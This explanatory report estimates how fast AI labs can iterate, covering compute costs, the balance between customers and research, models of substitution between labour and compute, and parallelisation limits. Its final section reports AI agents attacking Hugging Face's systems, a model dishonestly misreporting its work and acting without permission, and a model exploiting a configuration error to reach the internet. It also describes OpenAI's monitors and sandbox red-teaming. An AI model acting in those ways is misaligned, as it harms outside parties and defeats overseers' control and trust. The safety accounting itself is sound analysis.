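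The 15 cents is the real cost only if the chips would otherwise have earned nothing. When customers want more tokens than a lab can supply, every token its staff use is one it could have sold, so the real cost is closer to the full price. Anthropic has been in that position, so its researchers' agents cost it more than its accounts show.

Heavy users account for most of the total. A tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 of agent inference a day at API prices, and the next two-fifths use at least $600, so the average must be at least $940. If 2,000 people averaged $2,000 a day, they would use $1 billion of inference over 250 working days, which would cost about $150 million to run. That is 0.3% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spending on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

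A share that small could still become large within a year. If agent spending doubled every month while total compute tripled every year, agents would use about a fifth of OpenAI's compute after seven months and all of it before the end of the tenth. If the estimated share is four times too high or too low, those dates would move by little more than two months. Agent use will stop doubling every month before then, either because staff run out of useful work to give the agents or because the lab has to ration them as it rations chips for experiments.

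Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents on frontier models at the same time. That estimate assumes the chips do nothing else, and a single lab has only a fraction of them. Agents also launch experiments, which usually take more chip time than the agents themselves, and other models have to monitor the agents. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI.

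OpenAI already describes compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. The agents make this more likely because they remove some of those bottlenecks and use compute to do it.

### Customers and researchers on the same chips

Product work takes chips that research could use, and chips were short in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, even with investment heading for nearly $700 billion that year. Chips and software were becoming more efficient, but usage was growing faster.

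Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Even so, in the first half of 2026 it kept at least two-thirds of its compute spending for training, research and internal use, rather than using more of it to serve customers.

Using compute for research instead of serving more customers was expensive for Anthropic. It spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and received $16.29 billion from them, or $6.84 for each dollar spent. If it had moved $1 billion of compute from research to customers and earned the same rate, it would have taken in another $6.8 billion. The actual gain would have been smaller, since the keenest customers already had access and some of the research chips might not have suited the work. But even at a quarter of that rate, the $1 billion would have brought in about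 $1.7 billion.

In the third quarter, Anthropic eased part of the shortage by buying $5 billion of short-term capacity. It gave this as the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, though $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations also contributed. Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity in the near term. It hopes to replace this with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners will supply land and power and operate the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity.

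Some chips are better suited to serving customers than to training, which reduces the competition between the two uses. In May 2026, Elon Musk agreed to lease Colossus 1, a data center belonging to his company SpaceXAI, to Anthropic. In a post that Willison reproduces, Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer data center, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 contains several generations of Nvidia chips, and Tom's Hardware explains that in a large training run the fast ones would have to wait for the slow ones. A customer's request that needs only a few chips can run entirely on chips of one kind. A lab that serves customers from an old mixed cluster therefore gives up less training capacity than you would expect from the number of chips.

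Anthropic matches its work to different chips, using Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs for both training and inference. Moving a workload from one kind of chip to another takes engineering work, so a lab with a mix of chips can reassign its computing power less freely than if they were all the same.

### What customers give back

The most obvious return from serving customers is money. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. That was about $0.14 billion, enough to pay for roughly an eighth of its research compute. Investors paid for its research that year. In the first half of 2026, it kept 85%, or $13.9 billion, more than twice what it spent on research compute.

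Anthropic's bills will grow, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. If sales of Claude stalled, the company might have to cut purchases it can still cancel. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Most of its other agreements don't allow this, so Anthropic would have to find savings elsewhere, perhaps in research, its largest use of compute.

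Product work also improves research tools directly. OpenAI's researchers use Codex, which the company also sells, so fixes prompted by customer complaints help them too. Customers try a model on many more kinds of work than a lab's evaluations cover, and researchers learn from their failed sessions what to fix next. Someone still has to separate real faults from unclear requests, and a complaint doesn't give the lab a way to score the model's work during training.

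Making inference more efficient for customers also helps researchers, because RL, synthetic data and internal agents all depend on inference. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. If half of that cut came from efficiency, the same chips could do 125 tasks in the time they used to do 100. A research team that spent most of its compute on RL attempts could then run nearly a quarter more attempts on the same chips. Some of the added capacity would go to customers, since lower prices increase use.

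The staff that products need are harder to count. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any technology company on a list of 2,000 large public firms. These figures suggest that labs can earn a great deal of revenue with relatively few people. They don't show whether the best engineers work on products or on the next model, and Lambert's account of projects that failed because of distraction suggests that this matters more than the number of staff.

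### Can an estimate leave product work out?

In the LessWrong discussion of AI 2027, roottwo left out productization when asking how fast a lab can iterate internally. Whether that omission is reasonable depends on how far into the future the estimate extends.

Over a few months, the largest effect of serving customers is on the compute available for research. If Anthropic had served nobody in the first half of 2026 and used every chip for research, its research compute would have risen by at most 51%, from $5.93 billion to $8.95 billion. Researchers whose estimates Kokotajlo and Lifland collected guessed that ten times as much compute would make research 1.18 to 2 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, 51% more compute would speed up research by 3% to 13%. Even if progress were proportional to compute, the gain would be 51%.

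An estimate of the iteration cycle can therefore leave out time spent on interfaces, billing and marketing, because no experiment waits for them. An estimate of research compute, however, first has to subtract what customers use. Treating Anthropic's $8.95 billion as its research budget would overstate that budget by up to half. The split also moved from 51% to 66% in a year, so last year's share is a poor guide.

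Over several years, selling products helps a lab get more computing power. Many of the chips that a lab will use in 2028 depend on contracts it is signing now, and it can sign them only if lenders and shareholders believe that customers will pay. A lab with no products might iterate a little faster this winter but have far fewer chips than its rivals when their new data centers open.

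## Whether better research can make up for scarce computing power

A lab that orders more chips usually waits a year or more for them, but it can add research labour within days by running more AI agents. The main dispute about what limits AI research is how much this extra labour helps. If labour can replace computing power, a lab with many more and better researchers could make rapid progress on the chips it already has. If it can't, the extra researchers would mostly compete for the same chips.

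### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace at which AI software improves, L is research labour, K is the computing power available for research, and α is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). Economists call the inputs complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1), because each is of little use without the other, and substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1). At ρ = 0, the formula becomes Y = L^α × K^(1−α).

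Suppose the rate of research progress is Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is research labour and K is computing power. L, K and Y are all 1 for a lab today, and α is 0.5. If ρ is −0.5 and agents raise research labour a hundredfold while computing power stays the same, L^ρ is 100^(−0.5), or 0.1, and the sum in brackets is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. Raising that to the power −2 gives 3.3, so progress is only 3.3 times as fast. If ρ is −0.1 instead, L^ρ is 0.63, the sum is 0.815, and progress is 7.7 times as fast.

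If labour grows without end and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to nothing and only the compute term remains:

ceiling = (1−α)^(1/ρ) × K

The ceiling is 4 when ρ is −0.5 and 1,024 when ρ is −0.1. No ceiling exists when ρ is zero or positive.

| Research labour | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
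| 1,000,000 times | 4.0 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Without limit | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

If a lab had ten times its present research labour, the estimate would range only from 2.3 to 3.2, depending on the choice of ρ. With a thousand times the labour, it would range from 3.8 to 32. The dispute therefore matters less for estimating a lab's pace today than for forecasting what happens once AI systems do nearly all of the research.

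The ceiling also depends on labour's weight, α. With ρ at −0.5, lowering α from a half to a third cuts the ceiling from 4 to 2.25, and raising it to two-thirds lifts the ceiling to 9. When ρ is zero there is no ceiling, but a low α still limits how much extra labour helps. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers this case with a weight of about two-thirds on compute, where ten times the labour would speed up progress by a factor of only about 2.2.

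### The case that compute binds

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that better research can easily make up for scarce compute, but he first sets out the opposing case. (A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware.) On that view, researchers can't work out from theory which ideas will help, so they have to run experiments. Careful planning saves only a limited amount of compute, and each advance takes more experiments than the last because good ideas get harder to find. Once a lab with fixed chips had made its experiments as efficient as possible, its progress would slow, however many AI researchers it had.

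Epoch AI quantified this argument in a post that Davidson quotes. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.4, and with equal weights, unlimited labour could then speed up progress less than sixfold. Epoch AI concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson had heard that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between about 2 and about 100 times.

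Some improvements also pay off only at large scale. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer gave bigger efficiency gains as training runs grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growth in compute, rather than a long series of discoveries, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. By its extrapolation, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that helped more at larger scale. One was the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, and the other was a new balance between model size and the amount of training text. If this is right, a lab with many more researchers and the same chips would find fewer improvements than the historical rate suggests.

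### How much of frontier performance comes from scale

The largest measurement of what scale contributes comes from MIT. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted an equation in which a model's score y depends on its compute, when it came out and who made it:

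ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, the developer term what one company does better than others, and the remainder whatever is particular to a single model. Ten times the compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score about 69%.

Because compute enters the equation as a logarithm, every other advantage can be expressed as a multiple of compute. Over the whole period, methods shared across the field had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute. The most efficient developer's advantage over a typical small developer was equivalent to about 60 times the compute. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

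These factors are large, but the compute behind the best model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while the shared methods were worth less than a tenfold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, to scale. For GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of their data, the share is 88%.

This is strong evidence that a lab needs bigger training runs to stay at the frontier. It is weaker evidence about the pace of research, where the compute that matters is what a lab spends on experiments. In the equation, the effect of scale also includes the engineering that makes a run 5,000 times larger possible. The equation measures compute as a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens, which suits pretraining better than RL. The data end in March 2025.

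Research made a much bigger difference below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell about fiftyfold, and the companies' own techniques contributed about as much as shared methods. A lab that can train a model of a given ability with a fiftieth of the compute can run fifty times as many experiments on such models. Davidson's argument depends heavily on this effect.

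### Why AI research may differ from a factory

Davidson gives general reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures. Such estimates are hard to get right, and they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Applying them to a lab whose research labour grows a thousandfold means extrapolating far beyond the range economists have tested.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to find easier substitution. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's explanation that a sudden influx of workers has too few machines at first, but over time people invent ways of working that use the extra labour well. In a factory this can take years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab's work in days or weeks. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with an extreme example in which unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads,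 so the experiment needs no chips. This isn't practical, partly because the AI researchers would run on chips, but it suggests that labour can replace compute in principle.

A more specific objection is that the manufacturing figures measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. That is about the most that the manufacturing figure allows, even with unlimited labour of any quality. The survey is very small, but if its answer is roughly right, the manufacturing figure is too pessimistic for research.

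Davidson's most important point is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A software explosion would then increase the supply of experiments along with the supply of labour, so the added labour would not have to share a fixed number of experiments.

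Better researchers can also waste less compute by catching subtle bugs, watching runs more closely and stopping them as soon as the answer is clear. The researchers that Forethought interviewed disagreed about whether this would save a little or a lot. They expected larger gains in small experiments, because these mostly take up coding time and researchers find most bugs before they scale up. The savings would therefore be smallest in large experiments, where compute is scarcest.

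Davidson also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. After talking with AI researchers about what a lab could do with unlimited skilled labour, he thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. His conclusion that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 depends heavily on this judgement. He calculates ρ from the ceiling he finds plausible, so the formula adds no independent evidence.

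His last reason is that a lab needs only one route to better models that isn't limited by compute. The formula assumes that whichever is scarcer, labour or compute, limits progress. But if extrapolating from small experiments fails, the lab could improve the software around its models or use them to generate better data. This helps only if at least one such route can produce a lot of progress by itself, and nobody has shown that any of them can.

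Davidson still thinks compute could become a hard limit later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. He calls his note rough and expects that further research could change his mind.

### One researcher, and a lab with an abacus

Greenblatt objected to how Davidson and Epoch AI had used the formula, because both assumed that labour and compute count equally today. He thought their results depended heavily on that assumption.

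He imagined a world with today's chips and a single AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a median employee but thinks ten times more slowly. By the same formula, people in that world could conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster than Bob, yet real labs already go far faster than he does. In the reverse case, a lab has today's staff but its only computer is a man with an abacus. The formula would then imply that modern GPUs could make the lab only a few times faster, which is absurd.

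Greenblatt added a historical version of the argument. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by three or four. If the two inputs were strong complements, this uneven growth should have made labour a severe bottleneck, and adding more now would bring enormous gains.

The ceiling depends heavily on when labour and compute were in balance. Suppose ρ is −0.5, and labour and compute counted equally when labs had a hundredth of today's compute. Ignoring any growth in labour since then, K is now 100 and L is still 1, so Y is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1)^(−2), or 3.3. The ceiling is 4 × 100 = 400, about 120 times the present pace. If the inputs were in balance today, the same ρ would give a ceiling of 4 times the present pace.

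Davidson defended his starting point by noting that labs pay very high salaries for top researchers and that researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input can be worthless at the margin today. In Bob's world, nobody would pay for extra chips, because Bob couldn't use the ones he had. But Davidson accepted that the history is evidence against the simple formula, and this moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

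The history counts for less if the scarce input is experiments of nearly frontier size. Davidson measured these by dividing a lab's total compute by the compute of its frontier training run. If a useful experiment takes 1% of a frontier run, the number the lab can afford is

E = 100 × total compute / compute of one frontier run

Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute and its frontier run takes 50. An experiment of 1% of that size takes half a unit, so the lab has enough compute for 2,000 of them. Some years later, the lab has 100 times as much compute, but its frontier run is 200 times as large. An experiment of 1% of the new size takes 100 units, so the lab has enough compute for 1,000, half as many as before.

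Davidson guessed that something like this had happened over the past decade, with E falling slightly. Research labour would then have grown only modestly relative to E after allowing for duplicated effort, and a ρ of about −0.4 would no longer conflict with the record. It would also explain why labs spend so much on compute even though computation has become cheaper, since they need more of it just to keep E constant.

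Davidson's original note contains an objection to this version too. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This objection is less decisive than it looks, because a leading lab could have kept its own number of experiments steady by spending more, even while the world's total fell.

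Greenblatt's last case, like the slow corporation described earlier, is a lab with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly. Its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guessed that this lab would progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI, which would mean that OpenAI's actual staff make about ten times as much progress with the same chips.

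Davidson thought the strongest argument against the near-frontier version was probably its implication that the slow lab would have no use for more compute, because its staff couldn't even write the code for the experiments it already had enough compute to run. He found that hard to believe, since the lab could at least let a program search through model designs or run every experiment at full scale. Someone who believes in the limit could still accept the implication. Researchers at real labs want more compute, which shows that they aren't in the slow lab's position.

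### What labs' own spending suggests

The growth of compute relative to labour is hard to interpret without prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a lab would buy more of it per researcher even if the two were poor substitutes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) compares changes in the quantities of compute and labour with changes in their prices.

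They assumed that each lab buys whichever mix of researchers and compute gets a given amount of research done most cheaply. With the formula above, this implies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w their pay and r the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay. If σ is 0.5, the lab uses 3.2 times as much compute per employee and ends up spending a smaller share of its budget on compute. If σ is 2, it uses 100 times as much, and compute's share of the budget rises.

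Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from the data firm PitchBook and GPU rental prices from Epoch AI. Pay came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which makes the two strong substitutes.

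Their second specification replaces compute with near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by training compute. It allows for the possibility that researchers can learn from smaller runs, but assumes that this ability doesn't improve over time. The price of an experiment is now the price of compute multiplied by the size of the frontier run, and the equation becomes

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

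The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments (σ) was −0.10. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of extra labour can replace a missing experiment.

The two results differ because the price of compute fell relative to pay while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Labs meanwhile devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. Since compute was getting cheaper, this is what we would expect if labs could substitute it for researchers. But frontier experiments were getting more expensive, so the same increase in spending is what we would expect if labs had no substitute for them.

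Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI, which use a different definition, imply that the company used about nine times as much R&D compute on everything else as on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio does no harm, but a ratio that changed over time would bias both estimates.

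The estimate for raw compute is also less stable than the paper suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which is below 1, though Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar throughout. The estimate from the second specification stays close to zero or below it in every test.

It matters which side of 1 σ falls on, because that decides whether automated research could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the growth of algorithm quality A depends on research effort F:

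growth of A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ describes how the current quality of algorithms affects further progress, and λ accounts for losses when many researchers work in parallel. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a limit, and an explosion requires φ alone to be above 1. They find φ above 1 implausible, since progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

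The disagreement is about how small an experiment can be and still be informative about a lab's largest model. The Tülu 3 and Reflection teams did most of their testing on models much smaller than the final one, but neither relied on the smallest runs alone.

### How many researchers can work at once

More researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time. Epoch AI's head of economics, Trammell (2026), argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that growth models have left this out. They usually allow for diminishing returns, but assume that enough extra researchers can always double the pace of progress. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because it would take several successive rounds of finding, building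 and testing improvements.

Trammell proposes that effective research input is the smaller of two quantities:

effective input = min(research inputs, capacity to use them in parallel)

If a lab's tools let at most 5,000 researchers operate without duplicating one another's work, running a million agents produces no more progress than running 5,000. The lab can raise that limit with better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, but developing those tools is itself research.

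He identifies two obstacles in AI research. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and only advances such as faster chips can speed up that sequence. The lab also has to coordinate its researchers so that their plans don't overlap and they learn from each other's results. A lab can't avoid these obstacles by trying everything at once, because even if every parameter could take only two values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

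AIs that do research have some advantages over human researchers. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain when they take over the research. But copies of one model share its blind spots, as Wen and colleagues found with only nine copies of Claude. Trammell thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

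The limit on parallel research never matters if parallel capacity grows at least as fast as research inputs. It delays an explosion if capacity grows more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, and it may prevent one if capacity only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth. To find out which case applies to AI research, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate work.

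This limit would remain even if labour could easily replace compute. But it applies mainly to adding researchers, since a better researcher might need fewer steps to reach the same result.

### Coding, compute and taste in one model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the forecast that Newman criticised, combines most of these considerations. It treats coding and research taste separately. Coding labour and experiment compute combine through the substitution formula into experiment throughput X, and taste T multiplies the result:

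research effort = T × X

For coding and compute, the model's median ρ is −0.155, which is within Davidson's preferred range. The model also assumes diminishing returns to each input. It takes the square root of coding labour, so a hundred times as many coding agents provide ten times as much effective labour. It raises compute to the power 0.65, so ten times as much compute provides about 4.5 times as much effective compute.

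X has a ceiling when compute is fixed, so coding agents eventually stop helping, and a project that has automated its coding runs short of compute for experiments. Taste has no such ceiling in this part of the model because it multiplies throughput, just as the value of each cycle multiplies speed in M = V × S. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn's test gives some evidence that judgement saves compute, though only on small tasks.

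Once AI systems have better taste than people, the outcome depends on a race. Better software gives the AI systems better taste, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. The model writes the growth of software efficiency S as

growth rate of S = (research effort) / S^β

where β measures how quickly research gets harder. Suppose taste rises in proportion to S^m and throughput stays fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β), and progress accelerates only if m is greater than β. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, because it requires neither more chips nor better coding. With Eli Lifland's settings, it happens in 38% of simulations.

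Most of these settings are estimates or guesses, and the forecasters say that only some of the model's numbers come from data. The 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times, roughly the range that Davidson derived from the rest of the economy. The model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecasters' earlier work did, largely because they now expect smaller gains from AI help before that point.

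Lifland also adjusts the model's results for factors it omits. The model doesn't treat data as a separate bottleneck, which is one reason he moves his median date for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. It also doesn't allow a lab with abundant labour to shift towards research that needs less compute, as in Davidson's argument about alternative routes. Partly for that reason, Lifland raises his estimate of the chance that superintelligence follows within three years of automated coding from 43% to 60%.

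## Safety work and restrictions on training

OpenAI stopped some of its training in July 2026, after its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stopped some again in September. Anthropic also paused some training and later postponed its next base model. Forecasts of what a lab could do with thousands of AI researchers assume that they will be allowed to run, but OpenAI did not let them run for parts of that summer. roottwo had left safety out when asking how fast a lab can iterate, which was reasonable in 2025, because most safety work doesn't delay experiments.

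### Which safety work an experiment waits for

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests the model inside sandboxes, which are closed-off software environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, customers do. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The table below lists the safety work in roughly that order, and its last column describes the usual case.

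| Safety work | When it happens | What waits for it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | All the time | Usually nothing, though it uses the same chips and researchers |
| Checking data and RL environments for flaws | Before a training run | That run |
| Securing the sandboxes | Before a run, and again when someone finds a hole | Every run that uses them |
| Monitoring | During training and use | Nothing, unless an alarm stops the run |
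| Tests before internal use | After training | Staff who want to work with the model |
| Tests before release | Often when staff already have the model | Customers |

Someone estimating how fast a lab can iterate can usually ignore pre-release tests. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI hopes to do more RL on the same base model. Some of the RL compute spent on GPT-6.1 may have been wasted, but OpenAI didn't have to start again from pretraining.

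Tests before internal use matter more, because staff do research with the models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model from the employees trying it out, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

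*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new model to improve future ones. The wait sets research back by much less than two weeks, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, it would let them do 14 days of their current work in 11.7 days, so they lose a little over two days. They lose more time when the improvement is larger, up to seven days if the new model would make them twice as fast.

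The safety work that delays experiments grew during 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied formal risk assessment to released models, and only in some cases to models used internally. By September, OpenAI said it had moved safety work deeper into the model's lifecycle and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### What monitoring costs a run

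OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier RL runs. Since the summer, it has required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all inference with tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff from the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it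 is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the run.

OpenAI says monitoring adds compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. If generating attempts takes 70% of an RL run's compute, monitoring at that rate raises the run's total by 14%, and the same chips complete about 88 runs in the time they used to take for 100. This slowdown is steady, so an estimator can include it in the time a run takes.

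False alarms are harder to account for. If a run had one a day and each took two hours to resolve, it would lose 8% of its time, nearly as much as Llama 3's pretraining lost to all its interruptions. OpenAI has not said how often its alarms stop a run.

### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

OpenAI imposed several restrictions that overlapped, and they covered different work.

| Start | What stopped | When it resumed |
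|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The container service used for training, which runs programs in isolated environments | Soon, with heavy restrictions |
| After the July attack | RL on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Summer | The largest planned RL run | 28 August |
| 7 August | Astra work outside higher-security environments | As each workload moved to a secure environment |
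| 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 1 October |

The first three followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI went through its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and said the cost and delay to frontier research were great. It imposed the restrictions of 7 August because early evidence suggested that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without help. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, that meant slowing Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, a significant number of workloads had still not moved to the new environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, so other research had to wait longer.

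The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the start of the pause to 2 September, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed after 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, which puts the start at 20 September. During the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of the research environments, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found.

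RL training and internal use of the frontier models have resumed, but the models no longer have live internet access during training. In November, OpenAI still considered this the responsible approach, given the state of alignment research and monitoring. The restriction probably makes some RL environments more expensive, because tasks that use a website now require a copy of it.

The two-week pause and the 11-day pause took up 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October, about a third. If a post-training run takes 21 days, like the one that produced Olmo 3.1 Think, a lab could fit 3.5 consecutive runs into 73 days but only 2.3 into the 48 days outside the pauses. Ignoring the pauses would therefore overstate the number of runs on OpenAI's latest models by half. If the hold on the largest run began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

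The error would be much smaller for the rest of OpenAI's research, because the pause in July and August covered only RL on the latest models intended for release. The September pause also stopped staff from using the most capable models. Researchers who relied on agents presumably had to go back to weaker ones, so even work that needed no frontier training could slow down.

### Where Astra's chips went

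According to figures published by OpenAI, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after 7 August, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

These three numbers are enough to work out how much of the total Astra had before. If A is Astra's allocation and B is everything else,

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B is therefore about 2.93 times A, so Astra had 1 / 3.93 of the total, or about a quarter. The total fell by the part of Astra's loss that nothing replaced:

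0.15 × 0.592 × 0.255 = 0.023

or about 2%. For a lab with 1,000 GPUs on this work, the change would look like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

This is good evidence that compute moves quickly when a lab restricts one model. OpenAI adds that researchers reported finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. It concludes that new controls will tend to shift compute to other research instead of leaving it idle.

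The figures count only GPUs, so progress may still have slowed. Researchers may learn less about the next main model from an hour of RL on an older model than from an hour on Astra. If they learn half as much, the 128 extra GPUs replace only 64 of the 151 that Astra lost. The remaining loss equals 87 GPUs, or a third of the original work on Astra. The figures also leave out engineers' time, and OpenAI says the new security standards took substantial engineering work.

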